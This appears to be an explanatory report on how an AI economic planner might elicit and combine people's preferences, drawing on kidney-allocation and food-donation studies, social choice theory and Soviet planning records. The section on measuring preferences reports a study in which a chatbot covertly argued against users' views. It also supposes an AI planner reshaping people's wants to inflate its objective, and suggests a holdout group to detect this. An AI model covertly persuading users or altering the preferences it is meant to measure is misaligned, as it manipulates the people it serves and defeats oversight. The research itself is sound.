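To see how such scores are calculated, suppose that 75 per cent of respondents choose the younger patient when two patients differ only in age, and 60 per cent choose the lighter drinker when two differ only in drinking. The odds are 3 to 1 for the younger patient and 1.5 to 1 for the lighter drinker. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.10 and 0.41, so age weighs 2.7 times as much as drinking.

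Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ and assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The odds are then pᵢ/pⱼ, and taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference, so the weights of separate attributes can be added. If a young heavy drinker competes with an old light drinker, a case nobody has yet judged, the log odds are 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. That corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1, so about 67 per cent of people should choose the young one.

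The prediction assumes that drinking lowers everyone's score by the same factor, which is only roughly right. In Freedman and colleagues' results, heavy drinking divides a young patient's score by 9.7 and an old patient's by 6.2, when both are otherwise healthy. The weights are also specific to the cases people compared. For example, we can't tell from a choice between patients aged 30 and 70 how much a ten-year difference matters.

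A more serious assumption is that agreement measures importance. Suppose everybody thinks that, other things being equal, a kidney should go to the patient who lives a mile nearer the hospital. The log odds would be infinite, even if nobody thought a mile mattered much. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues warn that although their top patient type scored more than four times as high as the next, this does not make saving such a patient four times as important. The log odds for a 75 per cent majority would also be the same whether everyone leaned slightly one way or three-quarters of people firmly held one view and a quarter firmly held the other.

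Individuals also reason in ways that a weighted sum does not capture. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other uneven scales. For example, someone might ignore a patient's age unless the patient is at least 60. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

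Larger samples show the same wavering. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that people reversed their answers to controversial cases 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. *Moral Change or Noise?*, which followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions, found a range of 6 to 20 per cent.

Random mistakes would do little harm to the weights. If people gave the wrong answer one time in ten, about 18 per cent of repeated answers would differ, and the majorities in the example would shrink from 75 and 60 per cent to 70 and 58. Age would still weigh 2.6 times as much as drinking. But *Moral Change or Noise?* also found that the way several participants weighed cases had shifted significantly. A planner has to decide whether to follow their earlier views or their later ones.

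People can easily answer carelessly about imaginary patients, because a wrong answer harms no one. In *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, Sullivan (2020) gave people's choices consequences by having them allocate a transplant among real cats with kidney failure. Such consequences encourage care, but they also give people a reason to cheat. For example, a patient who learns that heavy drinkers rank low will be tempted to understate her drinking to her doctor.

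### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people inspect the weights a program had inferred from their choices. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. None took part as someone who ate the food. The researchers reasoned that the people who ate it knew little about how deliveries worked, and that pantry staff could speak for them.

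Participants each judged 40 to 50 pairs of organisations that differed in travel time, local poverty, size and other respects, and a program learned how much weight each person gave to each factor. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared the two, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules. One man kept his rules even though they predicted 76 per cent of his choices in a fresh test and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member noticed that judging pairs made her think about daily operations and favour short trips, whereas writing rules led her to favour poor neighbourhoods. Collecting more data with either method would not have settled which weights were really hers.

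The researchers then had everyone's models vote on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* reports a Gini index of 42 for the models' choices and 68 for the dispatchers', where 0 means every organisation gets the same amount and 100 means one gets everything. The median trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. Much of the gain in equality may have come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories, since choosing at random among eligible organisations scored 32. The models also favoured poorer areas, which random choice would not do, and this is better evidence that the participants' weights influenced where the food went.

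Participants could have gamed this process too. Someone from a small pantry in a poor district could help their pantry by favouring small organisations in poor districts, and might sincerely believe that this was right.

### Language models as stand-ins

An hour of paired choices is manageable for 23 people, but not for a whole population and every good in an economy. Researchers have therefore tried having language models answer on people's behalf. Park and colleagues built AI agents to represent about 1,000 people, using what those people said about themselves, including in two-hour interviews. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the agents reproduced people's answers to a large American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

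Ahn and colleagues argue that scores like this can be misleading, because a model can score well just by predicting what most people think. Suppose average support for a policy is 70 out of 100 and one woman's is 20. Her deviation from the average, −50, is the part of her answer specific to her. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the variation in such deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four. In the dataset where people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable, so the deviations were not mostly whims.

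More personal detail helped only a little. In one dataset, the share that a model explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no information about the person to 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with full records from earlier surveys. An ordinary regression on the same records reached 9 per cent, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

Language models match whole populations better than individuals, but they can still misrepresent the groups within them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well but exaggerated the differences between groups. Politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real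 Americans, but up to 67 per cent among simulated ones. In half of the American cases, a team that used the models to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one.

Some of the models' success may also come from the wording of questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares language models with simple programs that measure how similar two questions sound. The models generally did better, but on one set of questions the simple programs matched them when only a fifth of the human answers were available.

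Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models the same pairs of patients that Freedman and colleagues had used, along with others. The models agreed with people on easy cases, but many gave drinking more weight than age, while people did the reverse. In one set of pairs, about 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' answers. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Training on real people's decisions raised one model's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. A planner that relied on models without this training would greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

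Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests, although neither Ahn and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found that switching to a more capable model solved the problem. For now, simulated respondents look useful for trying out a questionnaire but unsafe for setting weights. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes a way to improve them but warns that they "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

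Simulated respondents also give anyone who wants to cheat a new target. Whoever controls the instructions to a model can change a million simulated answers at once, which is easier than bribing a million survey respondents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether "digital twins" of Brazilian citizens can predict their views on proposals they have not seen, and investigates how attackers might exploit such twins.

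### Wants that adapt to what is available

Even a perfect record of what people want may be a poor guide to what they should get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, a want that has adjusted to the available options. The people in the town without buses who stopped going out in the evening may now sincerely prefer to stay at home.

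The economist Amartya Sen gave a starker example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were especially deprived. A planner that allocated doctors by self-reported health would have sent them to the men. The widows would then have had even less reason to expect treatment. Sen concluded that policymakers should consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well fed and can move about freely, as well as how satisfied they say they are.

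Officials can abuse this idea by dismissing any want they dislike as adaptive. Elster offered a way to tell adaptation from learning. If someone moves to the city and comes to prefer it because she has learned something about both ways of life, she should still prefer it after she has to leave. If her preference reverses when she returns to the country, it was probably only an adaptation to her circumstances. A planner can seldom move people to test this, but it can run the buses for six months and then ask people again.

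### Measuring preferences can change them

An AI system that asks people what they want may also influence their answers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But people in such experiments agree to discuss a topic the researchers chose, which ordinary users may never bring up.

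*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but very small. The estimated effect on a yes-or-no vote was about 1 percentage point, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

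The covert arguments had so little effect partly because they seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies.

The larger figure is more relevant to a planner, because a system that asks people what they want raises the subject itself. Parson's personal assistants would do so constantly. An honest interviewer would presumably have less effect than a chatbot told to persuade, and the 21 points were measured right after the conversation. But some influence can last. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained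 three weeks later.

An AI planner could have an incentive to change what people want. Suppose the planner in the two-good economy learns its weights from how strongly people say they want each good. If it persuades northerners to want A three times as much, the weights go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the value of the objective rises from 60 to 150. But the country now makes 50 units instead of 60, and the south gets nothing.

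One safeguard would be to copy the experiment's design by keeping a random group of people whom the system never talks to and having human interviewers ask both groups the same questions. If the two groups' answers diverged, the system would be changing the wants it was supposed to measure. Someone would still have to judge whether it had misled people or told them something worth knowing.

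## Combining many people's preferences into one objective

Even if everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind, the planner would still have a separate ranking of the plans from each person. Merging them into one objective means deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Economists have looked for a neutral way to do this since the eighteenth century, and their best-known result is a proof that no voting method meets all of a short list of modest conditions.

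### Voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting is an obvious candidate because it treats everyone alike, but majority votes between pairs of options can fail to produce an overall winner. Suppose three council members have money for one project. The first prefers a clinic, then a bus line, then a library. The second prefers the bus line, then the library, then the clinic, and the third prefers the library, then the clinic, then the bus line. The clinic beats the bus line, the bus line beats the library, and the library beats the clinic, each by two votes to one.

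The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts the clinic against the bus line and then the winner against the library, the library wins. The clinic or the bus line would win instead if the chair held it back for the second vote.

Planners are especially likely to run into cycles because plans divide resources. If three equal regions vote on how to share 100 units, a split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which loses to 0, 40 and 60, which loses to the first split. Sen (1999) concluded in his Nobel lecture that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when everyone wants only a larger share.

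Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority rule. He proved that with three or more options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all five conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The procedure must work whatever rankings people have. It must produce a consistent ranking, without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. No one person may get their way on every comparison regardless of what the others want. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

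The last condition is the most disputed. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, never cycles but breaks this condition. Suppose the council adds a swimming pool to the list and awards four points for first place, down to one for last. One member ranks the clinic first, then the bus line, the library and the pool. The other two put the bus line first and the clinic second. The bus line wins by 11 points to 10. If the first member moves the bus line to the bottom of her list, it drops to 9 points and the clinic wins, although every member still ranks those two in the same order. A voter can therefore gain by misreporting her ranking, a complaint Borda reportedly answered by saying that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

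Cycles disappear when the options form a line, such as possible sizes for the clinic, and each voter likes sizes less the further they are from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other size. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. But a plan for a whole economy involves thousands of separate quantities, so discussion is unlikely to arrange all the possible plans along one line.

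### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's procedures use only rankings. In 1955 John Harsanyi started from richer information, namely how people choose between gambles, and reached a much more definite result. He assumed that everyone ranks gambles by expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and averaging the numbers according to their probabilities. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, if the planner also does this, and is indifferent between two options whenever everybody else is, then

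planner's utility = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are constants.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise, her utility from an apple is 0.6.

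The planner has to compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent and the planner must be too. Serving both people is therefore worth exactly as much as serving only Ann plus serving only Bob. When only Ann's fruit changes, the planner's ranking must follow hers, so the value of serving her is her utility multiplied by a fixed weight.

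Someone could reject the argument because they prefer one of the coin tosses. They might prefer the first because Ann and Bob share the same fate, or the second because one of them always gets something. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If Ann and Bob would benefit equally from the only available kidney, an equally weighted sum is the same whether a doctor gives it to Ann or tosses a coin to decide, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

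Someone who accepts every step still has to choose the weights. If the planner gives a value of 0.75 to Ann having a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.25 to the reverse, Ann counts three times as much as Bob. This is consistent with the theorem, as are both 3:1 and 1:3 in the two-good economy.

### What comparing people's welfare requires

To choose weights on any principle, the planner has to compare Ann's gains with Bob's. By the 1940s most economists believed this was impossible, because nobody can observe two people's minds and measure both on one scale. Arrow agreed and left such comparisons out of his framework.

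Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even if a planner knows how strongly each person feels, as long as each person's feelings are measured on a separate scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. Knowing who is worse off than whom is enough to remove it, even without knowing by how much. A planner could then, for example, choose the plan under which the worst-off person does best.

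The comparisons can also be rough. Sen remarks that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we can't measure everyone's feelings exactly. In the two-good economy, a planner who knew only that a unit for the north mattered between half and twice as much as a unit for the south would know enough to choose 40 A and 20 B.

It is harder to decide what to compare. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, rather than how satisfied they feel, for the reason illustrated by the widows near Calcutta. Income is easier to measure, but it doesn't show the hardship of someone above the poverty line who needs expensive kidney dialysis. Still, he accepts that the available data will often require a cruder measure.

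Maximizing total enjoyment can also give less income to people who get less enjoyment from it. Suppose two people share an income of 30, and because of a disability one of them gets half as much enjoyment as the other from any given income. If enjoyment rises with the logarithm of income, the total is largest when the disabled person gets 10 and the other person gets 20. Sen objects to this result, which follows from maximizing only the total.

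### How strongly to favour the worse off

Economists often use a formula that lets the planner choose how much inequality matters. If uᵢ is a positive measure of how well off person or group i is, the objective is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−e) / (1−e)

where e is the inequality-aversion parameter. At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the sum of the logarithms of uᵢ instead. At e = 0 it is a plain sum. As e grows, the result depends more and more on the worst-off group.

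Suppose plan P gives three equally large groups 2, 12 and 16, and plan Q gives them 6, 9 and 12.

| e | Plan P | Plan Q | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 | P |
| 0.45 | 18.15 | 18.09 | P |
| 0.5 | 17.76 | 17.83 | Q |
| 1 | 5.95 | 6.47 | Q |

Plan P ranks higher when e is below about 0.47, and plan Q ranks higher when e is above it. A small gain for someone at level u counts in proportion to 1/uᵉ. Under P, a small gain for the poorest group therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as the same gain for the richest if e = 0.45, and 2.8 times as much if e = 0.5. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to establish one of these figures and exclude the other, yet the choice between them determines which plan ranks higher, and the poorest group gets three times as much under Q as under P. A majority vote would choose P, because two of the three groups do better under it.

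A planner that measures satisfaction on an arbitrary scale can also alter the result without changing e. If the surveyors double all the scores of the first group, the plain sum switches from P to Q, by 33 to 32, but the ranking by logarithms stays the same. If they instead add 10 to everyone's score, the plain sum still favours P, but the ranking by logarithms switches from Q to P.

Harsanyi's theorem connects inequality to risk, though it does not supply a value for e. Sen objected that the utilities Harsanyi derives from gambles may not measure welfare itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this and show what follows if, for instance, utility is the square root of well-being. Each person then prefers 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the planner prefers 5 units each for two people to 10 for one and nothing for the other. This corresponds to e =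 0.5. One could therefore try to estimate e from how cautious people are about their own lives, though it isn't obvious that people who take more risks should accept a more unequal society. Parson would have a legislature set the strength of the preference for equality, as one of his four numbers.

### The AI Economist

Two early experiments show how much the designers' choice of objective matters. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten AI agents moved around a grid, gathered stone and wood, traded, and built houses for money. Some earned more per house than others. The agents learned to balance income against effort over ten simulated tax years, while the planner learned to set a tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

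The designers tried two objectives. The first was productivity multiplied by an index of equality. The second, which they called utilitarian, averaged the agents' utilities but gave an agent with a tenth of another's income ten times the weight. With four agents, the learned taxes beat a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 12 per cent on the first objective and 8 per cent on the second. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

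The Saez formula always scored higher than a simplified US federal tax on the utilitarian objective, but often scored lower on equality times productivity. An official could therefore have justified recommending either tax by choosing the objective that favored it.

Multiplying productivity by the equality index determines how much of one can make up for a loss of the other. A country that halved its equality index would keep the same score if its productivity doubled. If the index is one minus the Gini index, plan P scores 30 × 0.69, or 20.7, and plan Q scores 27 × 0.85, or about 23. Zheng and colleagues present the designer's freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of their method. It is an advantage for research, but it leaves the choice of objective to the designer.

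They also say their results are not ready for use as real policy. The richer agents in their simulation learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between years, and real taxpayers have many more options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same two points about the experiment: the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen objective, and the simulation leaves out any response its designers did not model.

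### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to win people's votes, so in a sense the voters chose its objective. Groups of four people played an investment game for money. In each round one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. They could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution scheme paid it out. After ten rounds under each of two schemes, the players voted on which to use again.

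The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players and their votes. A program then searched for the scheme that won the most simulated votes. When the researchers tested this scheme on new people, it won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares and 61 per cent against paying players in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5 per cent against a scheme that rewarded players for the proportion of their own coins they gave. In the most unequal games, it won 47 per cent against that same scheme, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

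The winning scheme rewarded players for giving a large proportion of what they had and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. It beat human referees by 63 per cent to 37. The researchers had trained these referees for about an hour and paid them for each vote they won.

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could let a majority exploit a minority. They trained another version on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal games, this version paid mainly the three poorer players, but the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. People preferred the original version by 57 per cent to 43. The richest player had some protection because the others needed that player's coins. A patient waiting for a kidney has nothing to withhold, so a planner trained only on votes could neglect a small group of patients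 without losing much support.

Koster and colleagues suggest adding minority protections to the objective. They see their method as a way to design policies for elected representatives to consider, not as a form of AI government.

### Aggregating preferences over policies

Researchers now study the same problem in the training of language models. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits one score to everybody's choices, and the model learns to give answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as compressing people's preferences into a single universal signal, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the result an implicit social choice rule. If 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, a model that maximises the score will always give short answers.

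*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) proposes voting on whole policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation. The paper objects to adding up scores because a person's behaviour may reveal which policy she likes best but cannot show whether her scores should be doubled, as the first group's were in the earlier example.

There are too many policies to list on a ballot, so Alamdari and colleagues treat them as points in a geometric shape. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies she likes less. They can use these ranks to calculate a Borda count, or give groups a veto in proportion to their size. Under the veto rule, a tenth of the population can block a policy if they all prefer more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to it. That protects small groups from the outcomes they like least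 without comparing one person's welfare with another's. The method is not fully neutral, though, because the volumes depend on how the modeller describes the possible actions. Describing one kind of action in finer detail could change everybody's rankings.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) return to adding up welfare but make it easier to limit the harm to individuals. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features the researchers chose. Under that assumption, one list of numbers summarises an AI system's effects on everyone's welfare, and finding the best system becomes a linear problem like the one in the two-good economy. A designer can then require that no person or group lose more than a stated amount, and calculate the best system that meets this limit. The paper applies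 this method to people's preferences about kidneys and food donations, among other things. Somebody still has to supply each person's weight and decide how much harm to allow.

### Limits, priorities and a range of plans

Some critics reject the search for one number. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) extends Benanav's kind of objection from a single monetary measure to algorithms in general. People disagree about what fairness means, and some of its meanings conflict. In the two-good economy, treating north and south alike by giving them equal weights leads to 40 A and 20 B, whereas the best plan with equal outcomes produces 26⅔ of each. Kloumann and Tygert would rather copy the legal system, which mostly prohibits certain acts and responds when things go wrong, than try to define the best possible society. They accept that one objective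 may be enough for something as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner.

Rights are particularly hard to fit into a single objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Sen's proof that letting each person decide some private matters can conflict with the rule that whatever everyone prefers is better. In his example, a prude wants nobody to read the only copy of a racy novel, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each decides about his own reading, the neighbour reads it and the prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award credits him with starting a long debate about how far collective decisions can allow for such rights. A planner could avoid this conflict by ignoring what people want others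 to read, but that means choosing to leave some preferences out of the objective.

The usual way to protect a right or a minimum standard is to make it a constraint. At weights of 3:1, the two-good planner makes 50 A and nothing for the south. If the law guarantees the south 10 B, the best plan becomes 45 A and 10 B. Weights alone could not single out this plan, because at 2:1 it only ties with its neighbouring corners, and at any other weights one of those corners scores higher.

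Constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. Guaranteeing 30 units of each good would take 90 tonnes of material, but the country has only 80. The planner then needs an order of priority. If the south's guarantee comes first, the best plan is 20 A and 30 B, and if the north's comes first, it is 30 A and 25 B. Ordered priorities are easy to explain, but they can produce extreme plans. If the south had first claim on as much B as possible, the planner would make 40 B and the north would get nothing.

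Planners can also publish several plans and leave the final choice to others. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies portfolios of policies for a family of objectives that ranks plans the same way as the inequality-aversion formula. For the three groups, a portfolio needs only P and Q, with a note that the better plan changes at about e = 0.47. A legislature would then only have to agree on whether e should be above or below that value. If each member has a favourite value of e and likes other values less the further they are from it, majority voting on e will not produce a cycle. But if the three groups voted in their own interests, two of them would still choose a value low enough to give them plan P.

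## Checking that the plan pursues the stated objective: the Soviet record

Once people have agreed on an objective, somebody still has to check that the plan pursues it. The Soviet Union offers the most evidence on this because its officials wrote almost everything down, and historians gained access to many of their records in the early 1990s. The State Planning Commission (Gosplan) drew up the national plans. It took instructions from the Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, and negotiated with the industrial ministries that ran the state's factories and mines.

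### How Gosplan drew up an annual plan

In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky describes the planning procedure of the 1970s, when he worked at one of Gosplan's research institutes. In the first quarter of each year, Gosplan set control figures for the following year. These were rough output targets, along with limits on the labour, wages and other resources each ministry could use. The ministries passed the figures on to their enterprises.

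Over the next two quarters, enterprises sent requests back up, usually for lower targets and more materials, because an easy plan brought larger bonuses and managers knew that some deliveries would arrive late or fall short. Ministries pressed their enterprises to accept high targets but usually sided with them in talks with Gosplan, because the ministries also had to answer for the results.

Gosplan drew up a material balance for each major product, an account with the expected supply on one side and its uses on the other. The 1981 plan required more than 2,000 of these balances. To estimate what industry needed, the staff multiplied each industry's planned output by a norm, the amount of steel or coal that one unit of output was supposed to take. For goods going to the shops, they started from the previous year's deliveries.

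Suppose that Gosplan expects to have 100 units of steel and that users request 110.

| User | Request | Equal cuts | Cuts by priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |
| Machinery | 35 | 31.8 | 35 |
| Railways | 15 | 13.6 | 15 |
| Household goods | 20 | 18.2 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 100 |

If the planner meets the first three requests in full, household goods lose half their steel. Households bear the cut, so they evidently come last, even though the leaders may have announced that the plan was for their benefit. Kushnirsky gives the usual order of priority as military industries, then industries that made means of production such as machinery, then consumer goods, and finally consumer services. The five-year plan for 1971 to 1975 promised faster growth for consumer goods than for means of production, but the attempt failed and the order of priority stayed the same.

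Cuts are imperfect evidence of priorities, because requests were often padded. If the makers of household goods asked for 20 units of steel in the hope of getting 10, halving their request still gave them what they wanted. Convenience also influenced cuts. Gosplan could have tried to produce the missing 10 units of steel, but if a unit of steel takes 1.5 units of coal, that would have required 15 more units of coal. If mining a unit of coal uses up 0.02 units of steel in equipment, the extra coal would have required another 0.3 units of steel, which would have required more coal, and so on. In total, Gosplan would have needed about 10.3 units of extra steel. This is easy to calculate for two products, but a correction could affect hundreds of balances, and Gosplan's staff did thousands of calculations by hand. It was much easier to take steel from saucepans, since no other industry needed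 saucepans to meet its target.

In the final weeks, ministers and their staff lobbied Gosplan with diagrams and tables for a share of the resources it had held back for such requests. Gosplan then issued the targets.

Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found that in the 1930s such targets were seldom final. The metals administration approved most of its enterprises' 1937 plans in August or September of that year, and until then the enterprises worked from provisional figures. Quarterly plans guided production more closely, but they also came late, and almost any superior could change them. In early 1933 the Politburo overturned that quarter's vehicle plan by tripling the allocation to Kazakhstan's party committee and reserving 90 per cent of cars for the bodies that controlled farms. The minister for aviation complained in 1946 that it was "better to have one plan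 than to change it twenty times".

In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in the Soviet archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005) note that searches of the ministries' files have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. An inspector checking whether a factory had followed the plan would first have had to decide which draft to use.

### Whose preferences resulted

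Bergson suggested judging Soviet planning by whether it produced the mix of goods the leaders wanted. Markevich and Gregory found this standard hard to apply, because in the normal course of planning the leaders gave only brief and vague instructions. The leaders had few staff to help them give more detailed ones. According to Gregory, in *The Dictator's Orders*, the party's Central Committee had a staff of 375 in January 1930, while each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000 employees.

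Stalin concentrated on a few large quantities. Gregory and Harrison report that the Politburo consistently set the investment budget, grain collections and the use of foreign currency. They infer that Stalin's objective was the surplus (output minus consumption), which he mostly wanted to invest. On this reading, consumption was a constraint, because people who received too little would work badly or rebel.

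For example, suppose workers produce 100 units if they receive 50 units of consumer goods, 95 if they receive 40, and 75 if they receive 30. The surplus is then 50, 55 or 45, so this planner would give them 40. Giving them 10 too many would reduce the surplus by 5, while giving them 10 too few would reduce it by 10 and might start a strike. Gregory and Harrison use a model of this kind to explain why the Politburo cut investment in 1933 and 1937, and why Stalin sent extra consumer goods to cities where productivity was falling. They reject the alternative explanation, that he had occasional humanitarian impulses, because of what they know of his character.

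The treatment of people who could not work supports this reading. During the famine of 1932–33, which killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people, the state directed food to those who could work in the fields and denied it to people already hospitalized for hunger.

Stalin got much of what he wanted at the level of the whole economy. Between 1928 and 1937 national output doubled and investment quadrupled. But the Politburo set investment in roubles and did not know how much construction or machinery the roubles bought. Ministries largely decided how to spend the money, and they bargained over the rest of the plan. In October 1935 the Ministry of Heavy Industry proposed to raise output by 19.7 per cent. Gosplan demanded 28 to 30 per cent. The ministry agreed to 26 per cent if it could have another 1.5 billion roubles for investment, and the Politburo gave it half that.

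Gregory compares two accounts of such decisions. In the hierarchical model, leaders with clear preferences send orders down. In the bargaining model, officials at every level compete for resources, and the outcome depends on their power. He finds that bargaining was widespread, though usually over small differences. An outsider who inferred the leadership's weights from the final plan would therefore partly be measuring how well each minister bargained.

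### Who got the vehicles

The economists Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory were able to test what influenced the Soviet leadership's decisions about who received vehicles from a special reserve. Motor vehicles were extremely scarce in the early 1930s, and the leadership kept this reserve apart from the ordinary allocation to ministries and regions. Lazarev and Gregory had the full record of requests from 1932 and 1933, with the case made for each, any letters of support, and the decision of a commission headed by the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

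*Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory, 2003) sets out four models of dictatorship and refers to the vehicle study for more detail. A scientific planner leaves allocation to experts who seek the best result for society. A "stationary bandit" (the economist Mancur Olson's term) expects to rule for a long time, so he invests in growth. A selfish dictator gives away scarce goods to buy loyalty. A referee settles disputes among powerful regions and industries. Either of the first two would have wanted the vehicles to go where they were most productive, so a good economic argument should have improved an applicant's chances.

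Lazarev and Gregory classified the arguments for each request as economic, such as a note from Gosplan explaining that the plan depended on the vehicle, or political, such as support from a powerful patron. Gregory and Harrison report that only the political variables helped explain which requests succeeded. The economic variables were statistically insignificant, and their estimated effects were the opposite of what an economic motive would predict. Gregory and Harrison conclude that the leadership gave out these vehicles for political gain.

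This is unusually direct evidence, because it covers refusals as well as approvals. But it concerns one good over two years, and the most urgent economic needs may already have been met from the ordinary allocation. The test also measured the arguments people made, which may have differed from their actual needs. Gregory thinks that, over his rule as a whole, Stalin mostly behaved like a stationary bandit and tried to limit political gifts. Gregory and Harrison suggest that Stalin may have tolerated more favouritism in the early 1930s, when his position was less secure. They also find that he punished favouritism in military matters when he detected it.

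### How proxies displaced purposes

Even a leader with clear priorities needs a way to measure whether factories are following them. Suppose a mill has to produce 1,000 tonnes of roofing sheet. At 10 kilograms per square metre, it can meet the target with 100,000 square metres. At 5 kilograms, it has to roll 200,000, which takes more work, so the manager will prefer thick sheet even if builders need thin. A target in square metres would lead the manager to prefer thin sheet, which might make roofs leak.

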